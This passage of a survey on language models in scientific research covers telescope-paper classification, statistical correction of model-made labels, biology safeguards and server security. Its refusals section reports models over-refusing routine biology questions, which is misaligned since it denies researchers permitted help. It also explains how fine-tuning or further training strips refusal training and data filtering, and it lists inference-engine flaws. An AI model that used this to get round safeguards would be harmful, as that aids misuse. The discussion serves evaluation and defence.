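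- **Science:** the paper uses the telescope's data to reach new results.
- **Instrumentation:** it describes instruments or engineering.
- **Mention:** it refers to the telescope without producing new results from it.
- **Not telescope:** the name refers to something else, such as a person called Chandra.

The training set has 80,385 entries labelled by experts, and the test set has 9,194.

The competition scores systems by F1, which combines precision P (the share of the system's "yes" answers that are right) with recall R (the share of the true cases that it finds):

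F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A macro F1 score is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Half of the TRACS score comes from identifying the telescope and half from assigning the four labels.

Rawat, Flek and Karimi (2025) used SciBERT, a 2019 model pretrained on scientific papers, in *Encoder Fine-tuning with Stochastic Sampling Outperforms Open-weight GPT in Astronomy Knowledge Extraction*. It is an encoder like the one for star spectra, but it reads text, and a small added layer calculates the labels from its output. SciBERT has about 110 million weights, compared with 20 billion for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, and reads at most 512 tokens at a time.

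The team cut each paper into pieces of 512 tokens and gave every piece the whole paper's label. One version of the system learned only from the first piece of each paper. The other learned from up to ten random pieces, because acknowledgments and grant sections often name the telescope. To label a new paper, the system labels its pieces and takes a majority vote.

| System | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| SciBERT without fine-tuning | 0.18 |
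| Random answers | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.31 |
| SciBERT, fine-tuned on first pieces | 0.72 |
| SciBERT, fine-tuned on random pieces | 0.73 |

Rawat and colleagues credit the fine-tuning, and the scores support this. SciBERT did worse than guessing before it was fine-tuned on the 80,385 labelled entries. Using ten times as much text from each paper raised the score by only 0.01.

They also present the result as showing the value of "domain alignment over sheer model size", which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The gpt-oss score is a baseline from the competition's website, apparently for a model with no training on the task. It is unknown how gpt-oss would score with the same training as the tool that beat it.

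A general model can also do much better than 0.31 without training. Wu, Peek and colleagues (2025), in *amc*, describe a system from the Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs science operations for Hubble and James Webb. It works in three steps:

1. A keyword search finds each sentence that might refer to the telescope and keeps three sentences on either side.
2. A small language model, gpt-4.1-nano, scores how relevant each passage is, and the software keeps the best 15.
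3. A larger one, gpt-5-mini, reads those passages with definitions of the four labels, then answers with supporting quotes.

This scored 0.84 and took third place, while Rawat and colleagues came sixth. The run took less than a day and cost about $10. An earlier version scored 0.80, partly because a badly chosen cut-off discarded weak mentions of a telescope. Both models are closed, but nothing in the design prevents a group from using open-weight ones.

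The choice of text given to the model may therefore matter as much as the choice of model. *Efficient Context-Limited Telescope Bibliography Classification for the WASP-2025 Shared Task Using SciBERT* (2026) likewise attributes its strong results to short, relevant context and a science-trained encoder. A group with tens of thousands of labels should probably try a small encoder first, since it takes little compute to train and runs fast. A group with a few hundred labels will usually do better with a language model and a good search step.

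An observatory that counts its science papers needs to know whether a system's errors make the count too high or too low, and an F1 score doesn't show that. Rawat and colleagues found that their system confused "science" and "mention" most often. In three of the four errors they print, it labeled a science paper as a mention. If that is typical, the count would be too low, but four examples are too few to tell.

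### How often the model or prompt changes the conclusion

Researchers can usually set up a labelling job in many reasonable ways. They choose a model, write instructions, decide whether to include examples, and convert the output into categories, and each choice produces slightly different data. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such choices lead to a wrong conclusion. They named the problem after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result.

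The team took 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, such as deciding whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. People had already labelled all the texts. Eighteen models relabelled them, using at least five versions of the instructions per task, and produced 13 million labels. The team tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "this label is more common in one group of texts than in another", for example in Conservative manifestos than in Labour ones. They ran each test once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed.

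| Labels from | Finds an effect that isn't there (%) | Misses a real effect (%) | Reverses a real effect (%) | Overall risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 50.3 |
| Random labels | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | 52.6 |

The overall risk is the sum of the other three columns divided by two, so it gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. A significance test at the usual threshold should find a nonexistent effect about 5% of the time, but tests on labels from the best models did so about five times as often.

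Highly accurate model labels could still lead to wrong conclusions. In one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 did so half the time. The risk of a wrong conclusion was as low as 5% for detecting humour and above 65% for some tasks on political ideology. Results close to the significance threshold were the least reliable, with error rates near 70%.

Baumann and colleagues also looked at what a dishonest researcher could do. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and instructions produced a statistically significant result. For 68.3% of the real effects, at least one combination reversed the direction. These rates are high partly because each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations. Ninety independent tests with a 5% error rate would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. The danger is mainly that a reader can't see how many combinations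 a researcher tried. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend registering the model and instructions in advance and reporting every combination tested.

The 31% may not hold in astronomy or chemistry, because many of the tasks call for political judgments, which are harder to label than a reaction temperature. It also doesn't mean that a third of published studies are wrong, since the team generated the hypotheses themselves, about half by splitting texts on keywords. They treated the human labels as correct, but a result just above the threshold with one set of labels can easily fall just below it with another. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. But going from 8 billion to 70 billion weights lowered Llama's risk by only five points, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

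### Correcting the estimate with hand labels

A group can measure the model's bias on a small sample and subtract it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this idea to averages, medians, regressions and other quantities. Survey statisticians have long used the version for averages, which they call the difference estimator.

Suppose the group with 50,000 abstracts draws 500 at random and has people label them. The model and the people compare as follows:

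| | People: observational | People: not observational |
|---|---|---|
| Model: observational | 115 | 40 |
| Model: not observational | 10 | 335 |

The model marks 155 of the 500 abstracts as observational, or 31%, while the people mark 125, or 25%. The model's average error is therefore six points, made up of 8% false positives minus 2% false negatives. Across all 50,000 abstracts the model's figure is 30%. The corrected estimate is the model's average over all the items minus its average error on the hand-labelled sample:

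30% − (31% − 25%) = 24%

The margin of error has to allow for chance in both parts. Let f be the model's label (1 or 0), y the human label, n the number of hand-labelled items and N the total. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

Var(f − y)/n + Var(f)/N

The difference f − y is +1 for 8% of the sample, −1 for 2% and 0 for the rest. Its average is 0.06 and the average of its square is 0.10, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The variance of the model's labels is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. The 95% margin is

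1.96 × √(0.0964/500 + 0.21/50,000) = 0.028

The result is 24%, plus or minus 2.8 points. The 500 hand labels alone give 25%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75/500), or 3.8 points. Without the model, people would have to label about 950 abstracts to reach a margin of 2.8 points.

The model marked 31% of the random sample as observational but only 30% of the whole collection, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many observational papers. The correction can also be seen as allowing for this by lowering the hand-labelled figure by one point, from 25% to 24%.

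### When the model's labels help

The second term in the variance is tiny when N is large, so the corrected estimate is more precise than one from the hand labels alone when the model's errors vary less than the quantity the group is measuring, that is, when Var(f − y) is smaller than Var(y). In the example, Var(f − y) is 0.0964 and Var(y) is 0.1875.

Rare attributes are much harder to estimate with a model's help. If only 5% of the abstracts were observational, the 500 hand labels alone would give a margin of error of 1.9 points. Adding labels from a model with the same 8% false positives and 2% false negatives would widen the margin to 2.7 points, even though the model would still be 90% accurate. The group would do better to use the hand labels alone.

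*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a weight, λ (lambda), that controls how far the estimate relies on the model:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (model average on everything − model average on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the hand labels. The software picks the value that gives the smallest variance. In the example, that value is about 0.71, which changes the estimate to 24.3% and the margin to 2.5 points. If the model's labels are useless, λ falls towards zero and the group loses little by including them.

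A group can also estimate beforehand how much hand labelling the model will save. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) finds that the fraction of labels saved is roughly R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions account for. In the example, R² is about 0.58, so about 210 hand labels plus the model's predictions should be able to replace 500 hand labels.

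Keeping the model's probabilities instead of only its final answers also helps, as *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) shows for regressions. An abstract that the model gives a 55% probability of being observational then counts as 0.55 instead of 1. Inference engines can return these probabilities for an open-weight model. The probabilities don't need to be well calibrated, because the hand labels correct them too.

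### Applications to real data

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on six datasets that already had full sets of trusted labels. They hid most of the labels, then counted how many they had to reveal to reach a given conclusion. Four of the six were:

| Question | Source of predictions | Labels needed, with predictions | Labels needed, hand labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are chemical modifications more common in the disordered parts of proteins? | AlphaFold | 316 | 799 |
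| Do more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms? | Image model | 189 | 449 |
| Is a gene's median expression above a set level? | DNA sequence model | 764 | 900 |
| Has the Amazon lost any forest? | Satellite image model | 21 | 35 |

The savings ranged from about 15% to 60% across all six. In every case, treating the predictions as the truth gave an interval that missed the true value, and on the protein data it greatly overstated the association. The team chose at random which labels to reveal, which ensured that the method's main assumption held. A real project has to ensure this itself.

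The same idea works for quantities more complicated than an average. *Two Point Correlation Function Estimation with Contaminated Data* (Farahi, 2026) applies it to the clustering of galaxies. Cosmologists measure how much more often than chance two galaxies lie a given distance apart, and use the result to study dark matter and dark energy. Catalogues made from images inevitably include some stars and quasars by mistake. The error rate also varies across the sky, for example with the density of stars in the Milky Way, and that variation can look like clustering.

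Farahi simulated a field in which about 30% of the objects in the catalogue did not belong there, with more errors in some regions than in others. Accurate labels, of the kind that spectra provide, were available for 10% of the objects. The uncorrected catalogue gave the wrong clustering at both small and large separations. The corrected result closely followed the true curve and had much lower variance than an analysis using only the labelled 10%. The correction needed no model of where the errors came from, but its guarantee requires astronomers to choose the 10% at random.

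That is difficult in practice. *Trustworthy scientific inference with generative models* (2025) points out that large surveys such as Gaia sample the sky unevenly and that only a small subset of their sources gets detailed spectra. If astronomers mostly take spectra of bright objects, the model's errors on those objects may be a poor guide to its errors on faint ones.

### What the hand-labelled sample has to be like

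The sample has to be random. A group that labels whichever papers are easiest to get, or only those with free full text, measures the model's error only on those papers. In a test on house prices, Song, Kluger and colleagues (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026) found that every method, including using the hand labels alone, gave biased results when the chance of having a label depended on the unknown value itself.

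Many projects check only the items the model flagged. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026), researchers used a language model to find news sentences that cite betting odds, and two people checked 303 of its candidates without seeing its labels. Precision was about 98%. The researchers note that this does not measure how many sentences the model missed. In the abstracts example, checking only the flagged ones would show that 115 of 155 were right and give an estimate of 30% × 115/155, or 22.3%, which leaves out the missed 2%.

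Researchers can label a larger share of the doubtful items, as long as they know each item's chance of selection and weight it accordingly. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) describes a correction of this kind for regressions, called design-based supervised learning, and reports low bias across 18 text-labelling tasks. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method that also lets people keep checking items until the estimate is precise enough. With ordinary confidence intervals, stopping when the result looks good makes the stated margin of error too small.

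The hand labels used to measure the error also have to be new to the model. If a group rewrites its instructions until the model's output matches the 500 hand labels, the model will make fewer mistakes on those 500 than on the other 49,500, and the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and found that it produces intervals that are too narrow. Contamination can have the same effect if the labels were public.

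The simplest solution is to keep two sets of hand labels, one for developing the instructions and one for the correction. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), which used a model to extract facts from research papers, refined the instructions on 26 papers and tested them on another 125. It then reported results for every question on which the model was more than 75% accurate. This cutoff leaves the bias in place, since a model that is 76% accurate on a yes-or-no question could still give a share of yes answers that is off by as much as 24 percentage points. The labels on the 125 papers could also have corrected the estimates, if the papers were a random sample of the collection.

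Groups that fine-tune a model such as SciBERT on their own labels often have too few to set some aside for measuring the model's error. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes how to use each label for both training and measuring error. The group divides the labels into, say, ten parts, trains on nine and measures the error on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has been held out once.

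### Criticism of the corrections

Several recent studies suggest that the gains are smaller in practice than the early examples imply. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) notes that even the version with an adjustable λ often brings little or no improvement. A model's predictions are usually better for some kinds of items than for others, and a single λ can't account for this. The paper proposes filtering out the less reliable predictions.

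Small samples are also a problem. In the galaxy data from *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference*, with 50 hand labels, the intervals from several corrected methods contained the true value only 83% to 88% of the time. With 1,000 labels, two of the methods tested reached about 95%.

Baumann and colleagues tested corrections on their social science tasks, with mixed results. When they combined hand labels with uncorrected model labels, they found nonexistent effects in 30% to 38% of cases. A correction using only 100 hand labels brought this down to about the expected 5%, but it also raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. Part of that increase comes from properly accounting for uncertainty, since the uncorrected analysis was far too confident. Yet using 1,000 hand labels and no model gave the lowest overall risk on average, about 20%. The models did poorly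 on many of these tasks, and poor labels add noise to a correction. A group whose model agrees with its experts less often than in the example above may do better to collect more hand labels.

### What a correction cannot repair

The method treats the human labels as correct. If the labellers count too many abstracts as observational, the corrected estimate will be too high by the same amount, and its margin of error won't show it. Wu and colleagues took 100 random entries from the TRACS training data and checked the ones where their system disagreed with the expert label. They found five problems, including a paper labelled as both science and a mention for the same telescope, and three papers with no main text to judge from. They would not have noticed an error that the system shared with the experts. The true error rate is unknown because nobody has had several people label the same papers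 independently and settle their disagreements.

Some labelling tasks are ambiguous and have no single right answer. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) found on educational texts that, for such tasks, pushing a model to agree more closely with human labels can teach it the labellers' noise and biases. Having two people label some of the same items shows how much they disagree, and sometimes the definition of a label needs fixing first.

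A correction also changes only the total, not the label on each abstract. About 5,000 of the 50,000 abstracts still have the wrong label, and nothing shows which ones, so the correction doesn't help someone who downloads the table to find all the observational papers on one star.

Estimates for small subsets of the data are also imprecise. If the 500 hand labels are spread evenly over 25 years of papers, each year has 20, and the margin of error for a single year is about 14 percentage points. A team that wants to plot a trend has to plan for this when it draws the sample, for instance by labelling more papers or by comparing decades instead of years.

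Finally, the measured error applies only to one collection and one set of model labels. The model's errors may change if the group adds next year's papers, rewrites the instructions or switches to another engine. The group will need new hand labels for any new papers, and after a change to the instructions or engine it will need to compare the model's new labels with the existing hand labels.

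## Refusals, hazards and security

Closed models sometimes refuse ordinary biology questions, which gives biologists a reason to use open-weight models. Astronomers rarely have this problem. Companies train their models to decline dangerous requests and often add a filter that blocks such requests. The training and the filters also stop some harmless requests, a problem known as over-refusal.

### Refusals of ordinary questions

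In September 2026, bioinformatics researcher Bede Constantinides and molecular biologist Joshua Quick tested two Claude models and four open-weight models on a question about finding microbes in patient samples, where most of the DNA is human. Laboratories can remove much of the human DNA with saponin, a soap-like substance that breaks open human cells, and an enzyme that destroys the released DNA. Quick asked how saponin acts on the cells and why the method works best in very salty conditions. All six models had tools for searching the literature, and Quick graded their reports. The pair published the results in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on the blog bede.im.

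| Model | Reasoning effort | Grade | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Maximum | 85% | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Maximum | 85% | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | High | 75% | $2.15 |
| GLM-5.3 | Maximum | 75% | $0.36 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | High | 70% | $0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 60% | $0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | Refused | $0.02 |

The test used only one question, and the person who wrote it also graded the answers. DeepSeek's grade changed by 25 points between two effort settings, so the ranking means little. The refusal is more informative, because the question concerns a routine step in diagnosing infections. Constantinides also found the filter inconsistent. In a single week, Claude Opus refused a question about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

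Larger tests suggest that over-refusal is uncommon and mostly affects a few models. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) gave 52 models 144 harmless biology prompts and 398 that they think a public model should refuse. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 78.7%. These two models mostly wrongly refused prompts close to sensitive subjects. Both also refused more than 95% of the dangerous prompts. The best open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, refused 47.1% of the dangerous prompts, and DeepSeek V3.1 refused 5.6%.

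A closed model's strictness can also change without notice. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models in July, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the dangerous prompts, up from 45.5% in the first run, while GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. Gemini still answered almost as many harmless prompts as before.

Refusals do the most damage to agents, because one refused step can stop a whole job. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on protein-design tasks in sets of three that differ only in how dangerous the target protein's source is. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, had the highest rate, yet it refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER. The two tests used different prompts, and hosting companies can add their own filters. A laboratory should therefore try its own questions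 on a model, through the service it plans to use, before building a tool on it.

### Why companies block biology questions

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the company's reasons for these safeguards. Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks, and Anthropic's tests indicated that it could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. Useful work can also look the same as harmful work. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

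Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked. A smaller AI system, called a classifier, detects these questions and sends them to the less capable Opus 5. In August 2026 the company retrained the classifier, which cut these transfers by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so the change helped professional biologists less than it helped patients and students.

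The risk depends on how much a model adds to what people could do anyway, and the evidence on that is mixed. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which beginners attempted virology-related laboratory procedures with or without help from mid-2025 models. The models made no statistically significant difference overall, but so many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The models seemed to help with some individual steps. Fable 5 is also much more capable than the models tested.

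### How adaptation weakens safety training

Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to answer dangerous requests even if none of the training examples is harmful. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), citing several earlier studies, reports that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely damage a model's safety. The astronomy and chemistry datasets in earlier sections contain thousands or millions of examples. Filters that screen training data for harmful text cannot catch this problem because the data contains no harmful text.

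Fine-tuning probably weakens refusals through a kind of catastrophic forgetting. Developers teach a model to refuse near the end of its training, and a scientific fine-tuning set usually contains only questions that get full answers, so it does nothing to maintain that behavior. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites work showing that harmless examples do more damage when the model's internal representations of them resemble those of harmful ones. Ordinary toxicology questions might well be examples of this kind.

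Groups that start from a base model face a simpler problem, because base models have little or no training in refusing. Their tool will refuse only if they train it on examples of refusals or merge in an instruct model.

*SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025) compared four science-specialised models with three general ones. The team works at Oak Ridge, which built FORGE-L, one of the specialised models. The first two columns of scores below show how often each model complied with harmful requests. The last column shows its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, which measure knowledge rather than willingness to help.

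| Model | Type | Complied, chemical and biological (%) | Complied, cybercrime (%) | Hazardous biology knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o4-mini | General | 0 | 18.5 | 87.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | General | 3.6 | 40.7 | 83.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | General | 14.3 | 52.8 | 65.7 |
| Darwin 1.5 7B | Science | 14.3 | 6.5 | 37.5 |
| Galactica 120B | Science | 56.3 | 16.7 | 62.8 |
| FORGE-L | Science | 69.6 | 16.7 | 11.7 |
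| SciGLM-6B | Science | 92.0 | 38.9 | 47.9 |

Three of the four specialised models complied with most of the chemical and biological requests. The specialised models mostly complied with cybercrime requests less often than the general ones did, perhaps because they knew too little to comply. Complying with harmful requests does not by itself make a model dangerous. FORGE-L complied often but did worse than guessing on the knowledge test.

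These results do not show that specialisation caused the difference, because Herron and colleagues compared different models rather than one model before and after adaptation. Galactica and FORGE-L were trained on scientific text from the start, so they had no earlier safety training to lose. The scores also imply that there were only 28 chemical and biological requests, so each one changes a score by 3.6 points.

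A group can measure the effect on its own model by running a public set of harmful requests through the backbone and the adapted version. It should run them on the engine that will serve the tool, because Pape and colleagues found that the choice of engine alone changed one small reasoning model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) by 8.9 points.

If the adapted model has become less safe, the group can fine-tune it again with examples of refusals. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes SPECTRA, a method that takes less computation because it needs no retraining. SPECTRA finds the pattern in the original model's internal vectors that goes with refusing and adds it to the adapted model's weights. The paper reports much better safety with the specialist skills intact. Lost safety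 is a small worry for an astronomy assistant, but a group should test a chemistry or biology model for it before publishing.

### Leaving hazardous data out

Anyone who downloads a model can remove a filter that runs alongside it, and can undo its refusal training with a little more training. Some developers therefore leave hazardous material out of pretraining so the model never learns it. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The public version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

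In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, measured the effect of filtering training data. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In one test, the models predicted which mutations damage a protein and were scored on how well their rankings agreed with laboratory measurements.

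As the models grew, the unfiltered ones improved by 0.196 on viral proteins (on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and the filtered ones by 0.071. On other proteins both improved by about 0.23, so the filter reduced the gains on viral proteins without harming the rest. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and predictions for some other viral families barely changed.

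The protection was also cheap to undo. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost abilities, at a cost that rose with model size but was no more than about $80 of processor time for the largest model.

Filtering a language model's pretraining data is a more durable safeguard than others, but it still does not last long. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models pretrained without text on dual-use biology (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses) withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them this knowledge, while a few hundred steps are often enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in that study would cost less than $100 at current prices. This would also require suitable data and some skill in machine learning, which are probably bigger obstacles than the money.

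Filtering also hinders science, because it gives a vaccine researcher a worse tool. Reversing it is inexpensive, which helps that researcher as much as anyone else.

### Managed access and the case for openness

Companies can instead offer their strongest biology models only to people they have checked. Vetted life scientists can apply for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* through its Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialised model, and eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply to use it since September 2026. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers a separate tier for its general models, where applicants explain who they are and what they plan to do. The company concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction"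 for legitimate researchers.

Marshall and colleagues propose that models refuse a very small set of the most dangerous topics for nearly everyone, answer dual-use questions for verified researchers, and answer all other biology questions for anybody. This seems better than blocking whole subjects, but it works only when the model runs on a server that somebody controls. Verification also favours established institutions over small laboratories and independent scientists, and approved users still have to send their data to the company.

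With an open-weight model, the user's access does not depend on a company's judgment of the research, and the company cannot change its refusal policy halfway through a project. Open weights also help safety research, because outsiders must be able to alter a model to test how well its safeguards hold.

One strict model protects little when others will answer. DeepSeek V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 dangerous prompts at least some of the time, though the test did not check whether the answers were accurate or usable. This partly supports openness, because refusals by Claude inconvenience researchers without making the information unavailable, but it also makes permissive open-weight models the weakest point. Nobody can recall weights after release, so the argument for openness gets weaker as the models get more capable in biology. It remains strong for most scientific tools, such as models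 that read star spectra or sort abstracts, because they offer little help to an attacker.

### Unsafe laboratory advice

A model's bad advice about an experiment can also hurt the person using it. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) surveyed graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame for *LabSafety Bench*. More than 10% regularly used language models to design experiments, and more than 30% had at least moderate trust in the models' suggestions.

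The team then tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. In one scenario, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers, and the model has to list the risks that remain even if nobody makes a mistake. On the multiple-choice questions without images, GPT-4o scored highest at 86.6%, and DeepSeek-R1 was the best open-weight model at 84.5%. No model scored above 70% on identifying the hazards in the scenarios. The models averaged 70.3% on naming common hazards but 52.9% on spotting how people might misuse the equipment.

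GPT-4o-mini scored highest on hazards, at 67.9%, partly because it wrote longer lists and so had more chances to match the reference answers. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list the same number of hazards, GPT-4o overtook it. Some mistakes were plausible enough to fool a student. When asked which two chemicals are more toxic together than the sum of their separate effects, GPT-4o chose benzene and carbon tetrachloride because both harm the liver. Those two chemicals' effects only add up, and the right answer was alcohol and chlorinated solvents.

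Fine-tuning on safety material substantially improved the smaller models. Giving models relevant documents often made them worse, whereas in the medical results, supplied sources made specialised training unnecessary. The newest of these models date from early 2025, and current ones are probably much better. A newer benchmark, *LABSHIELD* (2026), includes visual hazards such as hard-to-see transparent glassware. Whatever the model, a chemist should check a procedure against the safety data sheets before trying it, especially if the tool was not trained on laboratory safety.

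### Security of the server

An inference engine accepts requests from other machines, so a flaw in it can let a stranger take over the computer it runs on. vLLM has had several serious flaws of this type. One, listed in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) as *CVE-2026-22778*, was in how vLLM handled images and video from version 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), a default installation doesn't ask users to identify themselves, and setting an API key, which works like a password, did not prevent the attack.

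vLLM has another flaw in the feature that accepts vectors in place of text, which a group would use to connect a spectrum encoder. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) rates its severity 8.8 out of 10, because a user's data could crash the server and possibly run code on it.

Downloaded models can be dangerous too, since some come with their own code. vLLM has a setting that forbids such code, but from version 0.10.1 until 0.18.0 it ignored the setting for two kinds of model, as NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* records. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* appears to describe the same flaw, which it attributes to two incomplete earlier fixes, one of them for a flaw first catalogued in 2025. Version 0.22.0 closed another route, which worked only when the server ran in one particular mode, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026).

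University servers are likely to stay unpatched for longer than commercial ones. Often a doctoral student sets up the engine, and nobody takes over when the student leaves. Groups may also put off an update because it could break their own modifications or change their results.

The basic protections are fairly simple:

- Update the engine when a security fix appears, and subscribe to the project's security notices.
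- Keep the server off the public internet. If people elsewhere need it, put it behind a gateway that checks who they are, as Argonne does.
- Set an API key, but don't rely on it alone.
- Run the engine under an account that can't reach patient records or other projects' files.
- Download models only from publishers the group knows, and leave the setting for models' own code switched off.
- Turn off features that the tool doesn't use, such as image input.

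A group that needs an old version to reproduce a published result can keep a copy on a machine with no network connection and run everything else on the current release.

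## What scientific users need from model and software developers

De Haan's team trained AstroSage on astronomy, but Meta made the base model, and other people maintain the software that runs it. Most scientific tools built on open-weight models depend on outside developers in this way. Users of these tools need models that stay the same for years, enough information to explain a result, licences that allow research, and new base models when the old ones fall behind. Downloadable weights meet only some of these needs.

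### Fixed versions and known components

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, ask which scientific conclusions a researcher can draw from a closed model. They focus on research about the models themselves, such as measuring a model's accuracy. Scientists in other fields do this kind of research too, often without thinking of it that way. A chemist who tests a model on 200 papers before running it on 20,000 assumes that the test result will hold for the full run.

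A company can change a closed model while keeping the model's name, which Michaelov and colleagues call the versioning problem. They cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

A chatbot contains more than a language model, which creates a credit assignment problem. The company that runs it may add hidden instructions, filters, a web search or a calculator, and usually doesn't say which. If the chatbot balances a chemical equation correctly, a researcher can't tell whether the model did the arithmetic.

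The information restriction problem is that closed models return text and little else. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model understands that a camper without a pillow could stuff a sweater with leaves but not with water. With open weights, the researcher can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "leaves" and "water", even if it would have written neither. With a closed model, the researcher has to ask which word fits better, so the result also depends on how well the model answers questions. Closed models pose the same difficulty for scientists who want a confidence value for each label in a dataset.

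Michaelov and colleagues sort research goals by whether each kind of model is good enough:

| Goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how well a model does | Only if its version is fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if versions are fixed and components known | Yes |
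| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only with all three problems solved | Yes |
| Explain it from the model's internal workings | No | Sometimes, but may need training data or code |

They say that no closed provider they know of offers exact versions, lasting access to old ones and assurances that both can be trusted. They want reviewers to treat unjustified use of a closed model as grounds for rejecting a paper. In psychology, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, similarly recommend prioritising open models and standardising how researchers report their use.

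Open weights let scientists keep using the same version of a model, but someone has to specify that version. Developers can replace the files behind a model's name on Hugging Face, the site where most groups download models. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that the default version of OLMo 2 1B doesn't match the training checkpoint it should be identical to, which may have affected some of the study's comparisons. To guard against such problems, researchers working on *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) recorded a snapshot hash for every model they downloaded. The hash is a short code that identifies one exact version of the files. Recording it takes a minute, and a group that also keeps its own copy of the files can still use the model if the developer deletes the original.

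Groups without suitable hardware can rent access to open-weight models. Some hosting services return token probabilities, which give researchers much of the information they would otherwise lack. Michaelov and colleagues also point to two public services, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a European counterpart, where researchers can examine the internal vectors of widely used open-weight models for free.

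Engine developers could help as well, since different engines can give different answers from identical weights. An engine could write its version, the number format, the chat template and every decoding setting into each output file. The file would then contain most of what a methods section should record, including defaults that users don't know about.

Model developers can make their models run on the engines' standard code. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the strongest open-weight model, gives Transformers instructions that turn on the setting for running code supplied with the model. Security-conscious laboratories leave that setting off.

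### When a closed model is enough

The first two rows of the table cover a lot of science. If a researcher can check an answer independently, it hardly matters where the answer came from. OpenAI's research news page, *Science*, describes how GPT-6 Astra helped turn an idea for defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a lattice (a grid of points) into a detailed proof. Physicists can check the proof line by line, even after OpenAI retires the model.

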